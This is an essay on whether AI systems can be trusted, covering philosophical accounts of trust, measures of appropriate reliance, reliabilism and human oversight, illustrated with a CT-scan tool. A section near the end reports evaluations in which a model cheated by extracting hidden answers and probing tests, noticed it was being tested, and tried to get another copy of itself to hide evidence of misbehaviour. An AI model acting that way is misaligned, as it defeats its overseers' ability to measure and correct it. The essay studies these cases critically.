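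On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they set their clocks by his walk without questioning it, whereas Baier used the example to argue that they did not. Nguyen can accept this result, but he then needs another word for what distinguishes the neighbours from a friend whom Kant had promised to meet. Gordon (2022) raised the opposite difficulty with cases in which one person seems to trust another while checking that he does what he should. Nguyen would have to say that the person who checks is only relying on the other.

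According to Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, a person has "simple trust" in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without seeking further information about whether it is up to the task. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a physician would develop such trust in a diagnostic system. At first she keeps revising her opinion of the system as she uses it. She begins to trust it when she stops revising her opinion and just uses it. If she also believes that her trust is justified, it becomes "reflective trust".

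This account differs from Nguyen's in the case of a radiologist who doubts a tool but has too many scans to check it. She plans to go without further information, so she seems to meet the definition of simple trust. Nguyen would say she distrusts the tool, because she has not stopped questioning it.

### Trust as a quantity

Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed a more radical change in 2010, in work on "e-trust" between artificial agents. She treated trust as a property of other relations, much as speed is a property of a journey, rather than as a relation in its own right. When one agent relies on another to reach a goal, e-trust is the property of that relation that reduces the first agent's effort. The less effort the first agent puts into supervision, the more e-trust there is.

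Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this idea to people who use AI. He starts from the view that people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is appropriate if people follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, efficient if it doesn't waste time or attention, and calibrated if the system's real capabilities are what cause people to rely on it. Ferrario defines trust as a measure of how efficient this reliance is.

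His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, as his colleagues do. But he also compares its documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors on their rounds for second opinions, and has asked a data engineer to build him an interface for inspecting the system's technical details. When his colleagues tease him, he replies that "you can never be too sure". Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, but he trusts it less because he puts more time and effort into each decision.

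To turn this into a measure, Ferrario uses a formal model that Loi and colleagues published in 2023. It has two main quantities:

- **Monitoring** is the time and effort a person spends on overseeing the system and preparing to intervene. If the stakes are equal, more monitoring means less trust.
- **Stakes** are the gain she expects from relying on the system, net of possible losses. They depend on how confident she is that it will succeed. If monitoring is equal, higher stakes mean more trust.

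Bob's trust can therefore grow even if his hospital requires a fixed set of checks, because his confidence can still rise. It also follows that anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree. A system is trustworthy if its capabilities, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust.

Ferrario sees the main benefit in research. Researchers could give some doctors an ordinary system and others one that explains its outputs, then track how much monitoring each group thinks it needs. Trust might fall at first, while doctors spend time exploring the explanations, and rise later. He concedes that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically and that the estimate of the stakes needs further work.

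On a simple reading of the model, Bob also trusts the system less when errors are more harmful, even if he checks it no more closely. Suppose he is 95% confident in the system and a correct reading is worth 10 units to him. If an error loses him 10 units, his expected net gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If an error loses him 100 units, it is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Yet most people would say that a doctor who checks no harder when a life depends on the answer is showing more trust, not less. Ferrario could reply that his measure tracks efficiency, and that unchecked reliance is worth less when errors do more harm. But this defends the usefulness of the measure better than it defends calling the result "trust".

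Ferrario expects critics to object that trust between people involves feelings and norms that his measure leaves out. He replies that they assume, without argument, that trust in machines must resemble trust between people. That reply is fair, but it is also fair to ask why a measure of saved effort should be called trust.

### When more oversight means less trust

If trust consists in not monitoring, adding oversight reduces trust by definition. Accounts of trust in machines did not create this tension. Ferrario quotes a 2013 essay in which Baier wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and that increasing them displays less trust. But Baier also required good will, whereas the accounts of Taddeo and Ferrario rest mainly on the amount of monitoring.

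The European guidelines make human oversight a requirement of trustworthy AI. This is consistent with the aim of getting people to trust AI systems, even though oversight lowers trust on these definitions, because it lowers only the trust of the person monitoring, and only while she monitors. Ferrario points out that what she learns may be a good reason to monitor less later. In the CT case, the radiologist's checks reduce her trust in the tool without reducing the trust of a patient who checks nothing.

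Hospitals and other deployers often want staff who both trust a tool and oversee it, and these definitions conflict with that aim. An overseer who adopts Nguyen's unquestioning attitude toward a tool has stopped overseeing it. On Ferrario's measure, she can trust the tool more while still checking it, but only by becoming more confident that her checks will find nothing. A deployer that accepts either account should therefore want its overseers to have limited trust in the tool, and should not treat their growing trust as a sign that oversight is going well.

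### Who answers for a machine's function

In a 2022 account of medical AI, Philip Nickel defines trust as giving discretion rather than as the absence of monitoring. We trust a system when we let it decide something of value to us because we expect that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. A hospital that lets a diagnostic tool decide which scans a doctor sees first literally trusts the tool, but if the tool fails, the blame goes to its designers. A machine deserves trust if it serves its purpose well when people give it this discretion.

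Viehoff objects that trust and betrayal should have the same target. If a person feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone, then she trusted the engineer's competence or good will and only relied on the phone. Nickel would have to answer that one attitude can have two targets, with the expectation of performance directed at the machine and the moral expectation at its maker. That is possible, but it would concede the main point of the argument against trust in AI, since nobody would be entitled to resent the machine.

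Nickel's account also needs to cover people other than designers. Suppose a hospital uses the CT tool on small children after the developer has warned that it works only for adults. The hospital is to blame, not the designers. Nickel's approach can easily be extended to deployers, and it then resembles the view that trust belongs with the people around the system.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) attribute obligations to the machine itself. They define trustworthiness, for both people and machines, as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. The stronger a system's disposition to fulfil an obligation, the more trustworthy it is in that respect. The context in which someone calls a system trustworthy determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition must be.

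A machine gets its obligations from its functions, which may be of two kinds. Its design function is whatever its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function comes from the history of things like it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have the function of cutting for a similar reason, whatever the maker of a particular knife intended.

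Simion and Kelp apply this distinction to a diagnostic AI system that cannot recognise the simplest tumours because its design doesn't enable it to. The system does everything its design requires, so if a machine's commitments come from its design plan, this system is as trustworthy as one that finds such tumours. But cancer-detecting systems continue to exist partly because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp conclude that this system fails to fulfil its etiological function, which overrides its design function when the two conflict.

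Simion and Kelp consider a reply on Hawley's behalf, that a machine takes on further commitments by being a cancer-detecting system, as a person does by entering a role. They answer that particular products have design plans but cancer-detecting systems in general do not, so the reply leaves the source of the extra commitments unexplained. They also reject Hawley's idea that one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, since a self-driving car that never accepts an instruction breaks no commitment, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

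Simion and Kelp's account gives a reason for the properties that policy documents list for trustworthy AI. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because applicants need to know how to improve their chances. They suggest that a diagnostic system may need to be less explainable to patients, since few of them could understand the explanation.

The appeal to history exposes the account to two objections. A video feed survives because holding people's attention earns money. If the reason for its survival determines its obligations, a feed that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning is doing what it ought to do. Simion and Kelp could reply that only benefits to users count, but then a judgement about whose interests matter, rather than history, would determine the feed's obligations. The second objection is that the first system of a new kind has no history, so only its designers'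 intentions could show that it was defective.

"Obligation" also has a weaker sense here than it does between people. A heart that stops fails to meet the norms for hearts, but it doesn't wrong its owner. Likewise, Simion and Kelp can explain why the system that misses simple tumours is a bad system of its kind, but not why a patient could hold it to account.

### Appearances and working dogs

Mark Coeckelbergh asked in 2012 whether people can trust robots and based his answer on how robots appear to them. If a robot looks and behaves like a social partner, people may come to have "virtual trust", or quasi-trust, in it. On this approach, being trustworthy means appearing trustworthy in a social relationship, whatever goes on inside the machine. Ryan replies, in a passage that Viehoff quotes, that quasi-trust is misplaced trust and can deceive people about what AI can do.

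Coeckelbergh may well be right about how people respond to robots. But appearances are easy to fake, and Zholia Alemi kept up a false one for over 20 years. If trust in a robot rests on appearance alone, trusting a well-made fraud is as sound as trusting a well-made robot, and an account of trustworthiness should be able to distinguish the two.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that professionals who use opaque AI systems, especially in the armed forces and medicine, should see themselves as handlers rather than users, like people who work with dogs. A dog can learn complex tasks and perform them reliably, but it remains opaque and may disobey. Its training also affects how it does a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch runs as fast as it can, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Handlers can trust such animals without knowing what goes on in their heads,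 because long acquaintance has taught them to sense when something is wrong.

Wood proposes that the handler of an AI system acquire this sense in stages. She first helps train the system and deliberately tries to trick or break it. In the field, she decides whether the conditions are right to "take off the leash", and she is responsible for the consequences. Afterwards she helps investigate failures and has a say in any retraining. Wood thinks she should treat the system as a collaborator, although he doesn't claim it is an agent. On his account, then, a system deserves trust to the extent that someone who knows it well can foresee when it will go wrong and hold it back.

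Wood also discusses where the comparison fails. AI systems may be networked, so a single fault can spread to many machines, while a frightened dog affects only its surroundings. And soldiers can become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable; one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

A more basic problem is that familiarity can increase people's confidence without improving their skill. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but he admits in a note that owners do not always predict the animals' behavior as well as the psychologist. Familiarity also goes out of date when a developer replaces a model, which can happen overnight. A handler who still trusts her instincts about the old model may then be worse off than a newcomer who trusts nothing. In addition, most radiologists will never help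 train the tools they use. Wood's proposal therefore best suits small teams that keep one system for a long time.

It still counts against any definition of trust as the absence of monitoring. A good handler watches her dog closely and trusts it more than a stranger would. Her trust shows in what she lets the dog do, and she can let it do more because she is watching. Nickel's account, which is based on discretion, fits this case better than Nguyen's.

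### What a concept of trust is for

The dispute so far seems to be partly about what "trust" means. Viehoff accepts this and asks which concept of trust would be best for people to have. He sets four tests that philosophers on both sides already tend to use. A concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and allow for distrust as well as a lack of trust.

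Viehoff thinks neither concept is clearly better, provided everyone knows which one they are using. The agents-only concept highlights how trust can motivate another person, while Nguyen's highlights how deeply we have built something into our lives, which matters for phones as well as friends.

In practice, people don't agree on one concept of trust. Critics such as Ryan and Al see a danger that people may apply the word to AI while keeping associations that make sense only for people, such as the idea that a trustworthy party will answer for its mistakes. Viehoff replies that this mismatch can be removed either by teaching people not to apply the word to machines or by teaching them that it implies less when they do.

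Viehoff adds that if only agents can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, a person can decline to rely on a machine but cannot distrust it, a consequence he says critics overlook. He thinks this is a real loss when large companies, whose aims may differ from the public's, supply technology that people are more or less forced to use. Wariness and anger can help users keep their distance, even if a machine is not a fitting target for anger. Open distrust may also push designers to meet higher standards. A company could deflect that distrust by replying that trust was never the right word and that its customers had only relied on the product.

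The agents-only concept leaves more room for distrust than this suggests, because customers can still distrust the company, which can change the product. Viehoff's point is stronger when the developer has been honest and careful but its system still behaves unpredictably. A user might have no complaint against the maker of an AI agent and still want to watch every step the agent takes. "Distrust" is a natural word for that attitude, but "not relying" is wrong because she may be using the agent all day. Viehoff leans towards a moderate account like Nickel's, which extends trust to machines but keeps normative expectations. He admits that much depends on how people would use the word, which is hard to predict.

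Zanotti and colleagues similarly defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" by asking what it is for. They argue that the phrase is useful because, unlike "reliable AI", it also covers ethical matters such as fairness. In the European guidelines, accuracy and resilience to attack come under just one of the seven requirements.

Zanotti and colleagues propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI systems, with a shared core. In both, reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and trust provides a kind of guarantee to someone who is vulnerable. If you climb a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it, you depend on her strength and on her obligation not to let you fall on purpose. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy are supposed to take the place of that obligation. Because the two concepts are separate, they say, AI's lack of good will is no objection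 to their account. They don't extend trust to lifts or thermostats, which are less autonomous and have less influence on important decisions.

One of their examples is weaker than they suppose. Some skin cancer detectors that did well in testing perform much worse on patients with dark skin. This is unfair, but it also makes the detectors unreliable for those patients. A better example would be an accurate tool that breached patients' privacy.

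The idea of a guarantee is harder to apply to machines. The colleague's obligation protects the climber because the colleague can recognise it and act on it. Last year's fairness test protects a patient only if somebody keeps the system within the tested conditions and responds when it goes wrong, so the guarantee still comes from people. The phrase "trustworthy AI" is compatible with this if it is shorthand for a system that people have built and continue to manage in a trustworthy way.

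### How people speak and judge

Psychologists usually study what people mean by trust without first deciding whether AI can deserve it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), describes an unpublished study in which participants judged whether sentences made sense. They accepted "I trust the AI" as an ordinary thing to say, but rejected "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five".

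This is evidence that trust in AI makes sense to ordinary speakers. But it gives limited support to the accounts above, because Everett and colleagues think the study suggests that people believe AI can have good intentions. If so, the participants may have been applying an agents-only concept of trust to something they mistook for an agent. It would help to know how they judged "I trust the rope" and "I trust the ground", which Nguyen expects to sound natural even though nobody thinks a rope has intentions.

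Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied the many words people use in connection with trust and found that they fall into four groups, which make up two broader kinds of trust:

| Kind of trust | Dimension | A question it answers about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Capable | Can it do the task? |
| Performance trust | Reliable | Will it do the task every time, in varied conditions? |
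| Moral trust | Sincere | Is it genuine, or does it mislead people? |
| Moral trust | Ethical | Does it follow moral norms? |

People tend to judge machines by performance, but not always. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see the weapons as less moral, even though better sensors could make them more efficient than soldiers. The researchers also think sincerity matters more now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" to users.

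The dimensions of trust can conflict. In an example from Wood, a targeting system that holds back when civilians may be near is more ethical but strikes less reliably. A military unit fighting another army might find a purely offensive drone trustworthy, but peacekeepers would not, because their mission is different. A single score for "trust in AI" would hide these differences.

People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite much research in which people report trusting an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk is too high. They also describe an unpublished cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Yet their judgements shifted by similar amounts after advice from either, which a survey of stated trust would not have shown.

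Part of the difficulty is measurement. Some researchers ask both "Do you trust ChatGPT?" and "Is ChatGPT reliable?" in questionnaires, and treat the answers as measures of one attitude. Others use an economic game in which a player sends money to a trusted partner, who decides how much to return, and give the partner's role to an AI system. But an AI system probably doesn't value money as a person does, so it is unclear what a player who sends it money expects.

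Facts about usage can settle some of the questions in this debate. Ryan and Al make a testable prediction that talk of trust in AI will lead people to shift responsibility away from companies. Viehoff cites a finding by Malle and Ullman that people who think trust applies to AI agents are no more likely than others to hold them fully morally responsible. He also cites studies in which young adults were more inclined than older people to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seems autonomous, so the answer may change over time.

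How people talk about trusting AI cannot settle whether an AI system has commitments, because they could all say "I trust the AI" and be wrong about what is inside it. It also cannot show that a particular system deserves trust. Everett and colleagues distinguish sharply between actual and perceived trustworthiness, and note that evidence is mixed on whether making a system easier to interpret increases trust. A developer could therefore make a system safer without people trusting it more, or could increase their trust just by giving it a friendlier voice.

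## When relying on an AI system is justified

Both sides of the dispute about trust accept that people can rely on AI systems. A radiologist relies on a CT tool whenever she acts on its score, whether or not we call her attitude trust. Relying on the tool is a mistake if it is usually wrong. Relying on a good tool can also be a mistake if she follows it on the scans it misreads.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

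Appropriate reliance, which Ferrario builds into his measure of trust, means following a system when and only when it is right. Such reliance is hard to observe because a radiologist whose report agrees with the tool may have reached the same conclusion without it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. If there are two possible answers, either the person or the system must then be right:

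| First decision | Advice | Person switches | Person keeps her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one ratio. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first decisions that a person corrects after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first decisions that she keeps after receiving wrong advice. In symbols, with *i* running over the cases:

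RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ  and  RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

CAᵢ is 1 if the person's first decision was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 if the person also switched to the right answer. IAᵢ is 1 if the first decision was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the person also kept their answer. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose the radiologist's first reading is wrong and the tool is right on ten scans. If she switches to the tool's answer on six of them, her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.6. If her first reading is right and the tool is wrong on five other scans, and she keeps her answer on four, her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.8. Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always follows the tool has a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

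Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among participants who received advice without explanations, the RAIR was 29.59% and the RSR was 71.87%. The researchers take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the RAIR means that participants also kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. They kept their first answer about equally often in both situations, which looks more like reluctance to change their minds than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

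Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for a stricter standard, under which a person with AI advice must do better than either the person or the AI alone. Their participants did not meet it. A hospital should also care about this standard, since it shows whether combining the two is worth the effort. Researchers haven't settled on one measure. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of the field, there is still little research on whether the existing measures are valid across domains.

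All of these measures require knowing the right answer. A radiologist doesn't yet know it when she sees the AI system's score, so she needs some other reason to believe the score. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of reason.

### Seeing how the output came about

The first proposal is that transparency justifies believing an AI system's output. As Durán (2025) defines it in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and she has reasons to believe that the algorithm really did reach it that way. Durán rejects transparency as the basis for justification.

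Modern neural networks make this difficult, because no person can follow everything that happens inside one. Supporters of transparency therefore look for ways to understand part of it. Durán and Pozzi describe a method that measures how strongly each input affects an output. In their example, a system classes Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam with $14,000 in capital gains, as having a low income. This is surprising, since only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 report low incomes. One might suspect that his origin counted against him, but the method shows that his marital status, relationship and education affected the result most.

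Durán and Pozzi object that the explanation usually comes from a second program, which may be biased or leave out something important. Explaining the second program takes a third, and so on. Testing the second program on simple models whose workings are already known could stop this regress, but our confidence in the explanation would then rest on the test results rather than on understanding how that program works.

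A stronger objection is that an explanation can be complete and accurate while the output is still worthless. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. But even a perfect account of that pattern, which might mention the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, would give nobody a reason to believe that a man is a criminal.

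Durán mentions a possible reply in a note. The explanation would reveal that the network used features with no scientific connection to crime, which is a good reason to reject its output. The reply succeeds, but it suggests that transparency is more useful for exposing bad outputs than for supporting good ones. If the CT tool bases a high score on a label in the corner of the image, the radiologist should ignore the score. But if it bases the score on a bright patch in the brain, she still has to decide whether the patch is blood or a harmless calcium deposit.

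### Relying on a system that nobody can see into

Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed computational reliabilism for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, adapting Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people are justified in believing what they see in good light, though few could explain how eyesight works.

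Durán later extended the idea to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. Since nobody can observe this tendency directly, researchers look for indicators of it. Durán sorts them into three kinds:

- **Technical performance** covers how a team collected the data, built and tested the system, and handles its errors. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had poorly tested software, cryptic error messages and no independent safety mechanism, and it gave patients overdoses.
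- **Scientific practice** covers how far the system draws on expert knowledge and accepted theory. Wu and Zhang's network did well on technical tests but had no connection to research on crime. By contrast, the drug-discovery system BenevolentAI used known relations between diseases, genes and drugs when it proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.
- **Social scrutiny** covers what happens when other people examine the system and its outputs. After BenevolentAI's proposal, other researchers warned that baricitinib could leave some patients open to infections such as shingles, and the team accepted limits on who should receive it.

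Durán thinks good performance and sound science are necessary but not enough without scrutiny. He cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians assumed the model was comparing patients who received the same care, when care differed with the patient's background. A physician who sent asthmatic patients home because of the score could have endangered them.

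*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes adding to the list of indicators a record of people and AI performing better together than either does alone. This is close to Schemmer and colleagues' stricter standard.

The most serious problem for computational reliabilism is the rare but grave error. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical system that is generally reliable but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but this leaves open whether his doctors are entitled to keep using it as before. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) makes a similar point about generative models, whose invented outputs cannot be traced to any one defect. It argues that reliabilists must either take account of where a model's errors come from or accept that their assessments are inadequate for rigorous science.

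A reliabilist can reply that radiologists miss cancers too, and that nobody could rely on anything if one error were enough to rule it out. Durán adds that a system stops being reliable if it keeps failing over time. This answers the demand for perfection, but a doctor still doesn't know whether a missed cancer was bad luck or whether the system regularly fails similar patients. To find out, she needs information about the system's errors, such as whether they cluster by age, sex or equipment, but not necessarily about how the system works internally.

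Often nobody has done so. Durán and Pozzi worry that when only a few indicators are available, those few will have too much influence, which they call the "tyranny of the few". A hospital that knows only a tool's overall accuracy is in this position.

### A scan from the older scanner

Suppose the CT tool is right on 95% of scans overall. One scan in ten comes from an older scanner with noisier images, and on these the tool is right only 70% of the time. Its accuracy on the rest is then (0.95 − 0.10 × 0.70) / 0.90, or about 97.8%. For 1,000 scans:

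| | Scans | Tool right | Tool wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanner | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Other scanners | 900 | 880 | 20 | about 97.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The older scanner accounts for a tenth of the scans but three-fifths of the errors. If a patient was scanned on it, the chance that the tool has misread her scan is 30%, about thirteen times as high as for other patients. The 95% accuracy figure is correct as an average, but far too high for her and slightly too low for patients scanned on other machines.

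Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that instead of using a system's average reliability, we should measure its reliability over inputs similar to the actual one, and over cases where it gave, or should have given, a similar answer. The second condition matters here because the tool might be right almost every time it reports a bleed but much less often when it reports none. Buijsman gives the real example of software that classified faces by gender, which was about 99% accurate for white men but 65.3% accurate for the worst-served group.

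On this view, a radiologist who has never heard about the problem with the older scanner isn't justified in relying on the tool for those scans, although she may not be to blame. Her hospital may well be to blame, because it could have found the problem by sorting the results by scanner.

The range of scans can also be too narrow. If it contained only this one scan, the tool's accuracy would be either 0% or 100%, and nobody would know which. Buijsman concludes that the range should be reasonably large but not too large, but gives no exact rule for setting it. In practice, a hospital should divide the tool's results by anything that could plausibly affect them, as long as each group has enough scans to give a stable accuracy figure.

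Knowing where a system makes errors also allows better decisions. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, a person can do no better than always follow the system if it is more accurate than she is, and never follow it if it is less accurate. If the errors follow a pattern, she can choose case by case. Suppose the radiologist is right on 90% of scans from any scanner. Without looking inside the tool, she can follow it on all scans except those from the older scanner, which she reads herself. The tool's 880 correct scans and her 90 then make 970 out of 1,000, compared with 950 for the tool alone and 900 for her alone.

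This calculation depends on knowing how accurate the radiologist is, and hospitals often don't know. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes this its main objection to using computational reliabilism to settle disagreements between people and AI. The theory suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but in many high-stakes settings it is unclear which that is.

### When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

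Even the figure for the right scanner is based on past scans, and the world can change after a test. Buijsman gives the example of programs that predicted shoppers' orders well until the pandemic, when people suddenly bought large amounts of hand gel and face masks. A scoring tool therefore needs to be tested regularly on recent cases.

Language models and AI agents may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that a model's awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This undermines the assumption that a model mistakes a test for ordinary work. It doesn't show that the model behaved better when it noticed the test, and one run is weak evidence about other models.

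In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a related problem that it found when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve that predicts the model's success from that time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

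The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate therefore depended on what the evaluators did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
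|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the test suite can measure reliably. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not much more capable than its best competitors.

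Whether the lowest estimate is the cautious choice depends on what the estimate is for. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know whether an agent will finish a job within the rules, but it may understate the danger for someone worried about what the agent could do if it ignored the rules.

METR observed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that people had caught such behaviour, but warned that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A good test result is therefore ambiguous, because either a well-behaved model or one that hides its misbehaviour could produce it.

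This weakens the technical indicators that computational reliabilism depends on, at least for systems that can recognise a test. Evidence from ordinary use becomes more important, though a model may notice that it is being monitored there too. Transparency also becomes more useful than it was with the CT tool. METR could read the model's written reasoning, and it praised OpenAI for not training against that reasoning. Such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. The written reasoning may be incomplete, but it can reveal cheating that does not show up in a score.

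### Work with no single right answer

The two ratios apply directly only when a question has a single right answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. There is no single right answer when a language model summarises a patient's history or an agent plans a ward's rota. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice.

Durán's account allows for some of this, because he uses "true" to mean good enough for the purpose at hand. A summary for a doctor who is about to operate must mention that the patient takes blood thinners and must not invent an allergy. Somebody can check both points and count the errors. But two good doctors may differ on how much to include about an operation the patient had twenty years ago.

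User satisfaction is not enough to show that a system is reliable on such matters, since a system that agreed with everything its users said might get a perfect score. Satisfied users may also be poor judges of the work. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research suggesting that people may look less closely at an AI system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

A better approach is to set the purpose and limits in advance and ask several competent people, who don't know who wrote the work, whether they would accept it. Reliability is then the share of outputs that fall within the range they accept. But if two senior doctors reject a fifth of each other's summaries, it isn't clear what it would mean to call a model's summaries 95% reliable. How the system produced the work must also count, as the METR results show, because a program that passes every test by stealing the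 answers hasn't met the intended standard.

### Who answers for the errors

Even if the radiologist handles the older scanner's images herself, 30 of the 1,000 scans will be misread. The hospital can predict that number fairly well, but knowing it doesn't settle whom a patient may ask for an explanation if her bleed was missed, or who should pay for her care.

Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that when the decision to use a model needs a moral justification, the model's reliability alone cannot provide it. They hold that the deployer must also surround the model's outputs with robust human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper".

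Two hospitals might use the same AI tool to detect bleeds in similar patients, with the same results. In the first, a named doctor is responsible for the tool, investigates missed bleeds and can withdraw it from use. In the second, radiologists refer complaints to managers, who refer them to the developer, who points out that the tool is 95% accurate. Patients in both hospitals have equally good evidence about the tool, but only the first hospital has someone who must answer to them when it fails.

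## Whether human oversight can ground trust in the use of AI

Even if nobody can trust an AI tool, perhaps patients can trust its use, because using a tool is something people do. A hospital that puts a named doctor in charge of its CT tool gives patients a person to trust, which better accuracy figures could not do. Similarly, airline passengers trust the airline to inspect its engines and to ground an aircraft that fails inspection, though few of them wonder whether an engine could betray them.

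### The argument in four premises

Several authors come close to this view of AI, though none of them sets it out step by step. The numbered version here is a reconstruction and not any one author's position:

1. Trust needs someone who can take on a commitment and answer for breaking it.
2. The developer that builds an AI system, the deployer that puts it to use and the overseers who monitor it can do both.
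3. If these people can detect and correct the system's failures, their commitments cover what the system does.
4. Those affected by the system can have good evidence that these people do detect and correct its failures.

Therefore, those affected may trust these people and, through them, the use of the system.

Premise 1 is the commitment account of trust. On Nguyen's account, a climber can trust her rope. Someone who accepts that account can trust the system directly, so he doesn't need the argument.

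Premise 3 is needed because people cannot sensibly commit to things they have no influence over. A weather forecaster, for example, can promise to study the charts carefully but not that it will be sunny. Similarly, a hospital that cannot tell when its tool has misread a scan cannot sensibly promise that scans will be read correctly. It could still promise to pay for every error, as an insurer might, and patients could trust it to keep that promise. But most patients care more about whether a bleed is found than about who pays if it is missed.

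The overseers can miss some failures, since even a careful radiologist can miss a faint bleed without betraying anyone, but they must catch failures by more than luck. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump. He calls a successful jump with it unsafe because the parachute could easily have failed. Suppose the hospital catches most of the tool's errors only because one radiologist likes to stay late and recheck the day's scans. Its good record would get much worse if she changed her habits.

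Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about a particular system and the people around it. They may be true of one hospital and false of another that uses the same tool, and they can stop being true when staff leave or the developer updates the software. Either can also be true without the other. If a hospital oversees its tool well but tells nobody, its patients' trust is well-grounded but not justified, in McLeod's terms. If the hospital instead displays an impressive certificate for audits that never took place, patients may be justified in their trust even though it is not well-grounded.

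### Who holds similar views

The European guidelines of 2019 call for human oversight, but Sutrop (2019), in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that they don't explain what trust is or how to build and maintain it. She proposes to analyse the concept first and then ask under what conditions trust in AI is rational. The argument from oversight is one account of such conditions, though here they apply to the people who use AI.

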